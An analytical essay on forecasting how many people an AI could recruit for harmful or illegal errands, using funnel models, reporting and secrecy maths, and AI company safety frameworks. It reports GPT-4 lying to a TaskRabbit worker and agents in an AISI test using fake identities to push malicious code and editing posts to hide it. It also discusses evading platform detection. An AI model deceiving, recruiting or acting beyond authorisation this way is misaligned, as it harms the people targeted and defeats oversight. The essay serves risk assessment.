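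This screens people without guessing at their personalities. A CV often shows what access someone has, and the trial report, a harmless version of the eventual task, shows whether they can do the work and will take the money, though not whether they would break the law. China denies all of this, and a spokesperson called the allegations fabricated. The bulletin mentions prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn security clearances, but gives no figures.

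According to The Washington Post's *U.S. and allies say China is using job platforms*, security officials are increasingly concerned that China uses AI to flood career sites with fake profiles and job offers. That would make it easier to contact potential recruits, but it wouldn't increase the number of people with access to secrets.

| Campaign | Known approaches | Known recruits | Typical task |
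|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in Israel | Thousands in one text message, total unknown | At least 70 arrests | Taking photographs |
| Russia in Ukraine | More than 18,000 reports | About 1,380 | Arson and other sabotage |
| China in the UK | More than 20,000 people | No published count | Writing reports |

These are recruits that the authorities discovered, and in Israel many are still only suspects. The campaigns relied mainly on money, lies and threats. Unlike the Moonies, they didn't need anyone to believe in a cause, so an AI could copy much of what they did without being any better than a human at changing opinions.

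### AI systems that hire people

The best-known early case of an AI enlisting a person involved a paid job. OpenAI described the test when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had helped the model use the site.

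AI agents can now hire people through marketplaces such as RentAHuman. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 job offers there and found that about a third were posted through software connections instead of the website. Some offers were for abuses such as impersonating someone or getting past identity checks, at a median price of $25 per worker. A software connection doesn't prove that an AI decided to post the job, because a person may have told the AI to post it.

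At $25 each, 10,000 small tasks would cost $250,000 and might require no persuasion beyond a clear description. For a task that looks dangerous, the AI would have to pay more or hide the danger, as Iranian and Russian handlers do.

### AI systems that try to win people over

The most serious known attempt by AI agents to get strangers to help them without pay came during testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using agents based on seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

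In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

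None of this worked. A maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. However, AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

The incident is better evidence of what agents will attempt than of how often they would succeed. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, which leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. These nine weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. The failures don't prove much about persuasive skill, because an agent that succeeds with a quarter of the people it approaches would still fail with ten in a row about 6% of the time.

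The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI doesn't know whether they always understood that they were dealing with real people.

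Agents have had more success with harmless requests. In the AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue shared goals while people watch online, the agents organised a gathering in a San Francisco park in June 2025 that drew about two dozen people. The guests were recruited for only one small act, and many probably came because they were curious about an event organised by AI. An agent that hid that it was an AI couldn't draw on that curiosity, and the novelty would wear off if such invitations became common.

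### Users who act for an AI unasked

Some people have campaigned for an AI without the AI asking them to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite petitions and further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

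These users had become attached to the model over months of conversations they had started themselves, and they campaigned when they were about to lose it. Nobody hired them, and nobody has shown that they were persuaded to campaign. The average effect of a conversation written to change someone's mind is therefore a poor guide to how many people will do this. That number depends more on how many people use a chatbot for company and how they come to feel about it.

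Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, that people became more attached to chatbots that sought a relationship moderately than to those that sought one most strongly. In long-running studies, people also came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. This resembles addiction, and might keep people talking to an AI long after they stopped enjoying it.

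The GPT-4o protesters mostly posted messages, signed petitions and cancelled subscriptions. These are small acts, and people did them to keep a model they valued. Nobody knows how many of them would have run an errand or broken the law at the model's request.

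## What makes recruits grow more slowly or faster than contacts?

An AI that recruits ten people from a million contacts may recruit more or fewer than twenty from two million. It may recruit fewer if the most willing people have already joined or someone has reported the campaign to the police, and more if it finds a better approach.

### Running out of willing people

A campaign that can rank its targets will start with the most promising, so each further batch contains a smaller share of willing people. In the earlier screening example, 100 people in a population of a million are willing. With the imperfect test, approaching about 14,800 people reaches 36 of them and approaching 300,000 reaches 90, so about 20 times as many contacts reach only 2.5 times as many willing people.

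A campaign that picks targets at random avoids this problem until it starts contacting the same people again, which happens quickly in a small group. If separate AI agents pick names at random from a company's 1,000 employees without sharing a list of who has been contacted, 1,000 messages reach about 632 different people and 2,000 messages reach about 865.

Platforms can also limit growth by closing accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues think platforms are likely to tighten security as AI becomes more powerful. If each message has a 1% chance of getting the sender's account closed, an account sends 100 messages on average, so a million messages take about 10,000 accounts. The campaign can then grow only as fast as it can open new accounts, even if the AI can write messages faster.

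### People who report the approach

One person reporting a suspicious offer may be enough to expose the campaign. If each person contacted independently has a probability r of reporting it, the chance that none of N people reports it is (1 − r)^N.

| Chance that each person reports | No report from 100 people | From 1,000 | From 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
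| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose the first report ends the campaign, and each contact has a probability p of producing a recruit and a probability r of producing a report. The campaign can then expect at most p/r recruits, however many contacts it plans. In the earlier example of a risky task, p was 1 in 100,000. If 1 person in 1,000 reports the approach, the limit is 0.01 recruits, so the campaign has only about a 1% chance of recruiting anyone before someone reports it. People would have to be as likely to join as to report for the campaign to have an even chance.

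At that reporting rate, going from 1,000 to 2,000 contacts raises expected recruits by 37%, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds almost none. The limit on recruits rises in proportion to the number of reports needed to stop the campaign, so it is 100 times as high if stopping the campaign takes 100 reports rather than one.

Reporting can be an effective defence where it is easy to do. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) studied more than 14,000 employees of one company, who were sent simulated phishing emails over 15 months and given a button for reporting suspicious messages. Their reports made it possible to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and employees kept reporting over long periods. Even if only 1 in 1,000 people used the button, an email to all 14,000 would produce roughly 14 reports. A stranger's message on a private app is less likely to reach anyone who is collecting reports.

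Warnings might make people less likely to join and more likely to report. A warning that halved p and doubled r would cut the limit to a quarter. In the phishing experiment, warnings attached to emails were effective, but the training that companies commonly combine with simulated phishing didn't make employees more resilient and could make them more susceptible.

Israel has tried to warn its whole population about Iranian recruiters. The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment* describes how security officials enlisted religious leaders in 2026. One rabbi with a large online following made a video begging people not to cooperate. Some appeals were in Yiddish, for ultra-Orthodox Jews, who were the accused in at least nine of the more than 60 cases. Officials have still struggled to contain the problem, but more people might have joined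 without the warnings.

### How long recruits keep a secret

Recruits can also expose a campaign. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models secrets that a single leak by a participant would destroy. If each of N participants has a probability q of leaking in a year, then

φ = 1 − (1 − q)^N

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−tφ)

where φ is the expected number of fatal leaks per year. Grimes estimated q from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year, and the highest was 60 times that.

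The chance of exposure within five years reaches 5% at about 2,500 participants with the lowest estimate and at about 42 with the highest.

The model has mathematical problems. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that in some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret has come out falls as participants die. This is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* presents a later version that adds up the risk over time. Another problem is that φ can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure within a year can't exceed 63%, even if a million careless people know the secret.

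Robbins thinks the error about deaths hardly affects Grimes's conclusions, and that the inputs are also unreliable. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about PRISM, deliberately erring in the conspirators' favour. If only 300 knew, the estimated leak rate would be about 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the estimate could instead be too high, because Grimes used only secrets that came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. The true rate for a typical secret could be well above or below these estimates.

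Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's criticism that the people who exposed these three secrets were not conspirators. The FBI whistleblower, for example, revealed misconduct he had taken no part in. This matters even more for recruitment, because everyone who refuses an offer knows something about the campaign and has little reason to protect it. At one recruit per 100,000 contacts, a campaign with ten recruits has sent its offer to nearly a million other people. Applying Grimes's rate of 4 in a million to those people would badly underestimate the risk of exposure.

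Recruits who don't know what they are part of are less of a risk to the campaign. A courier who thinks the parcel contains documents can't reveal the plan, although the police may learn something from the delivery. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that small conspiracies that need no new members are possible even though secrets are hard to keep. A campaign that needs one accomplice may therefore be in most danger while looking for one.

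### When exposure doesn't end a campaign

Iran's campaign in Israel has continued despite years of publicity and arrests. In May 2026, thousands of Israelis received another mass text offering payment for intelligence work. Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former Shin Bet official, told The New York Times that his wife gets a text like this every other day. He thinks Iran may consider the campaign a success even if it recruits only one or two people out of thousands.

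Police say Iran stepped up its recruitment after October 2023 and again after June 2025, according to Israel National News. Iran loses a recruit with each arrest, but police can't reach the recruiters, who can open new accounts. The texts that openly come from Iran also have no hidden sender to expose. For a campaign like this, the chance that nobody reports it is almost no help in predicting how many people it will recruit.

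Exposure is much more damaging if it lets someone remove what the campaign depends on. A company that discovers a plot to steal a password can change the password, and a developer that catches its own AI recruiting people can shut it down. A criminal group running a downloaded model on its own computers would be harder to stop.

Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, as long as it stays secret until it achieves its aim. If a recruit can copy some files in an afternoon, the secret only has to last that long. An AI that spends months building a following has to keep its secret for much longer, unless its supporters wouldn't mind learning the truth.

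### Recruits who bring in others

A campaign can grow beyond the people it contacts if recruits bring in others. If each recruit brings in R more on average, N direct recruits lead to a total of

N + NR + NR² + … = N/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) gives an example with an R of 0.5. An initial 10,000 people pass on a message to 5,000 more, who pass it on to 2,500, and so on, until it has reached 20,000. In a longer version of the article, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) advise most big companies not to rely on viral spread, and to combine it with traditional advertising.

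When R is below 1, the total number of recruits is still proportional to the number of direct recruits. A small error in estimating R changes the total more as R gets closer to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by 25%, while raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last until something stops the growth. With an R of 1.2, 100 direct recruits grow to a total of about 3,200 people after ten more rounds. Eventually, fewer willing people are left to recruit. In a standard epidemic model, an infection that starts with a few people and has an R of 1.2 dies out after reaching about 31% of those who could catch it.

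Religious recruitment shows how much an introduction might help. *Networks of Faith*, a 1980 study by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, compared ways Mormon missionaries met potential converts. The first two columns of this table give its results, as reported in the blog post *Networks and Religion* (2014). The last column is calculated from the first two.

| How missionaries met the person | Share who converted | Introductions per convert for R to reach 1 |
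|---|---|---|
| Going door to door | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Referral | 7–8% | 13 or 14 |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | Nearly 50% | About 2 |

Most of the difference between the first and last rows may be due to selection. Stark (1998) explains in *The Basis of Mormon Success* that friends and relatives have often already made the person seriously interested by the time the missionaries get involved. If a member had to talk to 20 friends to find one who would come to a meeting with the missionaries, the success rate per friend would be 1 in 40, still 25 times the door-to-door rate. Poulsen suggests that the best approach for missionaries may also depend on region and culture.

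Social ties matter in violent movements too. Everton's review, also called *Networks and Religion*, cites a study of the global Salafi jihad in which 83% of those who joined did so through some kind of social tie. Any given friend of a jihadist could still be unlikely to join. If each member had 100 friends and one of them joined, nearly every new member would have come through a friend, even though 99% of friends stayed out.

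Ties may also help a group keep its recruits. In a doomsday group that Stark and Bainbridge studied, 14% of the leaders' direct relatives quit, compared with two thirds of members who had no relatives in the group.

Experiments on AI persuasion don't measure R. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. An AI could try to use those relationships by asking recruits to approach their friends. People might do that for a petition, but someone who fears prison will probably ask very few friends, and any of those friends might go to the police.

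A campaign that tells its recruits to keep quiet loses most of these introductions. The Hare Krishna movement had a similar problem. According to the blog post, it required members to cut ties with outsiders, so it had to recruit strangers in public places, while other groups in the same study got more than half their members through friends and family.

### Contacts that succeed or fail together

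An AI campaign can share information across all its conversations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) to define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that act on shared information, adapt to feedback and pursue a common aim. If one agent finds a better approach, the others can start using it at once. But if the agents use similar wording, a platform that learns to recognise it can block them all.

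This makes the total much harder to predict, even if the average stays the same. Suppose a million contacts produce ten recruits on average. If the contacts are independent, the total will nearly always be between 4 and 17. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared flaw stops the whole campaign before it recruits anyone, a 40% chance that it gets ten recruits on average, and a 10% chance that a discovery raises this to 60. The overall average is still ten:

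50% × 0 + 40% × 10 + 10% × 60 = 10

| | Independent contacts | Contacts with shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of recruits | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no recruits | 0.005% | 50% |
| Chance of 50 or more recruits | Practically zero | 9% |

The average stays the same because the expected number of recruits is the sum of each contact's chance of success, whether or not the contacts affect one another. When contacts tend to succeed or fail together, a campaign is less likely to recruit even one person, as in the earlier example of a search for one accomplice, but a campaign that needs 50 people gains a chance it would not otherwise have.

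Very little dependence is enough to do this. In the example, the correlation between the results of any two contacts is only 0.00003, but a million contacts form about 500 billion pairs. A forecaster who checked a few thousand conversations could not detect a correlation this small.

Reports can be correlated too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the offer looks innocent to everyone and nobody reports it, and a 50% chance that it looks suspicious enough for 0.2% of people to report it. The average reporting rate is 0.1%, and the chance that none of 1,000 people reports it is 57%. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that chance would be 37%.

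When an AI recruits for a dangerous act, its conversations seem more likely to fail together than to improve together. A platform may recognise repeated wording after a handful of reports, while the AI might need hundreds of thousands of conversations to learn which pitch recruits more people. Using different models, scripts and accounts for separate groups of targets could reduce the risk of a shared failure, but if the AI applies lessons from one group to the others, mistakes can spread as easily as improvements.

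## How should a test result be turned into a campaign estimate?

A useful estimate starts from what a plan needs and ends with the chance that a campaign would get it. This takes five steps:

1. State how many recruits the plan needs, what they would have to do, who could do it and by when.
2. List every stage between the first message and the finished task, and define each one clearly enough to count who passed it.
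3. Measure the pass rate of each stage among people who passed the stage before, and label any unmeasured rate as an assumption.
4. Give each rate a range instead of a single value, and work out the range for the final number of recruits.
5. Report that range, together with the chance of reaching the number the plan needs.

An estimate should use the effect measured at the point when the campaign needs people to act. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points right after the conversation, but by only about 5 points a month later. A campaign should use the immediate effect if it asks people to act on the spot, and the one-month effect if it returns to them a month later.

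The ranges should cover more than sampling error. In the test that offered people $1 to chat, 0.9% of people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. Given sampling error, the true share for that advertisement is probably between 0.7% and 1.1%. But published uptake rates for written conversations range from 0.4% to 10%, depending on how the AI reached people and what counts as a conversation, so a forecaster who doesn't know how a campaign will operate needs a much wider range.

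A single estimate can hide enormous uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' figure of $100 per voter persuaded by video advertisements is based on cautious values for the price of a view and the share of the effect that remains outside the experiment. With Google's lowest price estimate, $2.70 per thousand views, and the most optimistic expert's estimate of that share, 60%, the cost falls to 9 cents per voter.

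### What zero successes mean

Suppose an AI asks for something dangerous in 300 test conversations and nobody agrees. If each person has a probability p of agreeing, the chance of getting no successes in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 conversations, the upper limit is about 1%, and at that rate a million conversations would still produce 10,000 recruits.

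The limit is not a prediction that 10,000 people would agree. Much lower rates fit the result even better, as this table shows.

| True rate | Recruits from a million conversations | Chance that 300 conversations produce none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.7% |

A test of this size therefore can't tell a campaign that would recruit ten people from one that would recruit a thousand.

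Ruling out a recruitment rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a success. Chen and colleagues calculated a cost of $2.39 per conversation on Prolific, so the test would cost about $717,000. Prolific also had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them talked to the AI and refused, the upper limit on the recruitment rate would still be 27 per million conversations.

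The rule also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people a campaign would talk to, and that the AI in the test is as persuasive as the one in the campaign. So it may not hold for a campaign that selects its targets or uses a newer model.

The limit is less alarming for a campaign that contacts strangers, because few of them enter a conversation. If 0.9% of a million people do, a compliance rate of 1% would bring in 90 recruits from 9,000 conversations. This assumes that people who answer strangers are no more willing to comply than the participants in the test.

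### Measuring one stage at a time

Researchers can try to avoid huge tests by splitting a rare outcome into more common stages and testing each stage separately. If recruitment has three stages and 5% of the people who reach each stage pass it, 1 person in 8,000 passes all three. Seeing ten people pass all three would take about 80,000 participants, but seeing ten pass a single stage would take only about 200. Testing each stage on its own group of 200 might therefore seem to be enough.

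But the third group has to consist of people who have already passed the first two stages, and finding 200 of them means starting with 80,000. Engineers who simulate rare failures avoid this problem by copying a simulation when it gets close to failure and running each copy onwards. Researchers can't copy a person, so measuring stages separately saves money mainly when the early stages are cheap, such as sending texts.

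Using fresh volunteers for the later stages is cheaper but can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 1% of people are eager and have a 50% chance of passing each of two stages, while everyone else has a 1% chance. With fresh volunteers at each stage, an average of 1.49% would pass each time, and multiplying the two rates gives about 2 recruits per 10,000 people. The true figure is 26, because about a third of the people who pass the first stage are eager.

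The error goes the other way if the people who answer a stranger are less willing than the volunteers to do anything afterwards.

A forecaster can check compliance rates from paid volunteers by making the same harmless request to them and to people who answered a real advertisement. If 10% of the volunteers and 5% of the others comply, the forecaster has some reason to halve volunteers' compliance rates. The correction might be different for a dangerous request.

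### Testing the people most likely to agree

Another approach is to test more of the people who seem likely to agree, then give each group its proper weight:

overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + …

Suppose a questionnaire identifies 1% of the population as promising. Researchers test 5,000 of these people and 5,000 others. Fifty people in the promising group agree, and nobody in the other group does. The estimated overall rate is

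1% × 1% + 99% × 0% = 1 in 10,000

or 100 recruits per million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 people would be expected to contain only one success, which would be hard to distinguish from a fluke.

This approach can show that willing people exist much more easily than it can set a tight upper limit on how many there are. Allowing for chance, the promising group contributes between about 74 and 132 recruits per million. But by the rule of three, up to 0.06% of the other group could be willing, which would add 594 per million. Lowering that upper limit to 100 per million would take about 30,000 refusals from people who don't look promising.

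In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI mostly got existing supporters to sign. This gives some guidance on whom to test for political acts, but nobody has comparable evidence for serious crimes. A poor questionnaire wouldn't bias the weighted estimate if both samples were random, but it would leave most of the willing people in the large group, where a test is likely to miss them.

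### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

AI developers have a similar problem, because a model may behave well in a thousand tests and still do something dangerous once it has answered a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts such failures from small tests.

They start with the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts looks harmless if the researchers try it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%. They convert each probability p to a score:

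score = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to predict how dangerous the worst prompts will be in a much larger set.

Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, with ten times as many prompts. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

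The method worked fairly well on models from Anthropic. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When the test had found no highly dangerous prompts, their forecasts of how common such prompts would be were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. Forecasts from a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts were wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, another case in which a curve fitted to ordinary cases predicted extreme ones badly.

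This method is hard to apply to people because it needs each target's probability of agreeing. Researchers can estimate that probability for a model by giving it the same prompt 500 times, since it doesn't remember earlier attempts, and they can often calculate it directly. A person remembers the question, so researchers get only one independent answer from each. If all 300 people in a test refuse, the results don't show who came closest to agreeing, so the researchers have no highest scores to fit a line to.

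Researchers could make 20 different harmless requests to each person and use the share they agree to as a score. The scores might show how unevenly people respond to such requests, but extrapolating from them would predict who is most willing to do harmless things. That would be of little use for predicting crime if the people who grant every small favour aren't the ones who would break the law.

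The method also assumes that the test and the real world draw on the same kinds of prompts. Jones and colleagues note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it. A recruitment campaign would similarly choose its targets and change its pitch. And if 1 person in 50,000 would do anything for a cause, a test of 1,000 people will probably include no one like that, so the line won't account for them.

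The technique is more promising for estimating how often an AI would try to recruit anyone. If an AI pursuing its own goals has to start the recruitment, the number of conversations in which it does so is another stage of the funnel. Jones and colleagues also used the technique to forecast how often instructions for ordinary jobs, such as being a health assistant, would lead a model to choose options that increased its power. They tested this with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model would do in a real conversation.

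### Simulated people and forbidden requests

A researcher can have one AI try to recruit another that plays a human target. At five cents per side, 300,000 conversations would cost about $30,000. The recruiter could ask for anything, since nobody would be hurt.

These simulations can show whether a model will try to recruit people, what it writes to them and which scripts fail after a few messages, but not how many real people would agree. If the researcher describes 1% of the simulated people as desperate for money and ready to break the law, the number of recruits depends mostly on that 1%. If the researcher lets the model decide what the simulated people are like, the number depends on how the model was trained to portray people. A model trained to refuse crimes may also refuse them when it plays a simulated person.

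Checking simulated people against real ones on a mild act is sensible but not enough. A simulation that reproduced the petition results perfectly could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about a dangerous act, which is how much the two populations in the threshold model differed. Running more simulated conversations wouldn't correct this, because it reduces only the random error.

Researchers can test harmless acts with real people and explain the deception afterwards. The study design in Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes and behaviour and ends with a debriefing. Although a debriefing can correct a false belief about an investment, it can't undo a theft. Asking someone to commit a crime can also be illegal.

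Researchers might use requests that only look improper, such as delivering a sealed envelope to a stranger without asking what is inside. Participants could still feel distressed or ashamed when they learned the truth, and many would agree only because they assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. Forecasters therefore have to assume a compliance rate for the most serious acts, which they can compare with the results of real recruitment campaigns.

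### A worked estimate for a million people

Suppose a plan needs ten people who will each knowingly carry out one illegal errand, such as delivering a package they believe is stolen. An AI approaches a million adults once each. It asks those who reply for a small, harmless favour, then asks everyone who does the favour to run the errand.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
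| Share of people approached who enter a conversation | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2% | Measured |
| Share of those who do the favour | 2% | 6% | 20% | High value measured with paid volunteers, others assumed |
| Share of those who agree to the errand | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Assumed |
| Share of those who carry it out | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |

The low and central values for uptake come from Chen and colleagues' unpaid and paid advertisements. The high value is the share of people who exchange ten or more texts with an AI, according to a firm that sells the service.

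For the favour, the high value is 19.7 percentage points, the larger of the two effects on petition signing that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The compliance rate was at least this high because it includes people who would have signed anyway. The smaller effect was 12.8 points. The central value is about half of that, and the low value is 14% of it. The 14% is the median expert estimate of how much of a video advertisement's effect would remain outside an experiment, so using it for a chatbot is a guess.

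The other two rows are guesses throughout. The table below shows how many people would be left after each stage.

| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In a conversation | 4,000 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Did the favour | 80 | 540 | 4,000 |
| Agreed to the errand | 0.08 | 5.4 | 400 |
| Carried it out | 0.02 | 2.7 | 320 |

Even the most favourable assumptions here give 320, compared with 10,000 from the naive method of taking 1% of a million. The estimate for the small favour is much less uncertain than the one for the errand, because its high value is 50 times its low value, compared with about 13,000 times for the errand.

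The full range from 0.02 to 320 is too wide to be a fair summary, since all four inputs would have to be at their lowest or highest values at once. Suppose instead that each input has a 90% chance of being within its range, that the errors are independent, and that each input's logarithm follows a normal curve. The width of each range, in powers of ten, is log₁₀(high/low). The widths then combine as follows:

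combined width = √(0.70² + 1.00² + 2.00² + 0.43²) = 2.38

This gives a 90% range from about 0.2 to 43 recruits. If paid experiments overstate every stage, the errors aren't independent and the range should be wider.

The same assumptions give the chance of reaching different targets.

| Recruits the plan needs | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 78% |
| At least 10 | 23% |
| At least 100 | 2% |

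The plan in this example needs ten people, so it has roughly a one in four chance of succeeding. The average number of recruits is about 11, because a small chance of a very successful campaign raises it. A forecaster who reported only that average would make the plan look likely to succeed.

These chances leave out failures that would stop the whole campaign. If there is a 50% chance that someone shuts the campaign down before it recruits anybody, all three chances halve, and the chance of recruiting ten people falls to about 12%.

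To find which input matters most, a forecaster can vary one at a time and keep the others at their central values.

| Input varied | Recruits at its low value | Recruits at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a conversation | 1.2 | 6 |
| Doing the favour | 0.9 | 9 |
| Agreeing to the errand | 0.3 | 27 |
| Carrying it out | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The share of people who agree to the errand adds far more uncertainty to the estimate than any other input, about 70% of the total when measured by the squares of the widths above. Knowing uptake exactly would barely narrow the 90% range, from 0.2–43 to 0.2–38. Knowing that exactly 1% of people who did the favour would agree to the errand would narrow it to 0.6–12.

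Measuring that share directly would be a huge undertaking, even if it were ethical. To show that the share is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 refusals from people who have already done the favour. At the central rates, finding those 3,000 people would mean approaching more than five million people and holding 50,000 conversations.

Iran's campaign in Israel provides a rough check. It recruited at least 1 in 143,000 of the people it approached, or 7 per million, which is above the central estimate of 2.7 but well within the 90% range. A lower rate is plausible for an unpaid errand after a single approach, because Iran paid its recruits, contacted many people more than once and mostly asked for photographs. The low estimate of 0.02 per million would be hard to defend for a campaign that offered money as Iran's did.

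### What company frameworks ask for

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

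Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The April 2026 version of the framework added lower warning levels for some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, meaning a person uses the model to cause harm. An AI that recruited people for its own purposes would fit better under the framework's provisions on misalignment, which concern models that undermine human control.

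The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, with levels from "low" to "critical". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone. This threshold tests how persuasive a model is with typical people. An AI that could recruit one person in 100,000 for a serious crime would fall far short of that level, but could still find ten accomplices in a million conversations.

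OpenAI dropped its persuasion risk category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The earlier ratings were a weak guide to recruitment. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing the medium rating of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were. Such judgements rarely match how much messages change people's views.

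The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Thezvi strongly objected to dropping persuasion altogether.

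OpenAI's 2025 framework still covers a related ability under "long-range autonomy," a research area whose definition includes tricking people when a longer operation, such as a cyberattack, requires it. This is close to recruiting a single insider, but the framework sets no threshold for how often the trick has to work.

In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over AI. For the other three, OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be, and sets three levels of risk. It does neither for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks monitoring models after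 release may work better than testing them beforehand.

Monitoring has an advantage for rare events because a company can observe far more conversations than any experiment could include. But the company can observe only its own service, so it may never learn that a recruit ran the errand offline or that a criminal group used a downloaded model.

The Preparedness Framework remained in use after the new document appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after a security incident and signs that an upcoming model had dangerous hacking abilities. The announcement did not mention persuasion.

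None of these frameworks states how many people an AI must be able to recruit before the company acts. A company could set such a threshold in the same terms as the worked estimate, for example a 10% chance of getting ten people to knowingly run an illegal errand after approaching a million. The invented campaign, at 23%, would exceed that threshold, but only because of the assumed 1% rate of agreeing to the errand. If that rate were 0.1%, the campaign would have almost no chance of getting ten.
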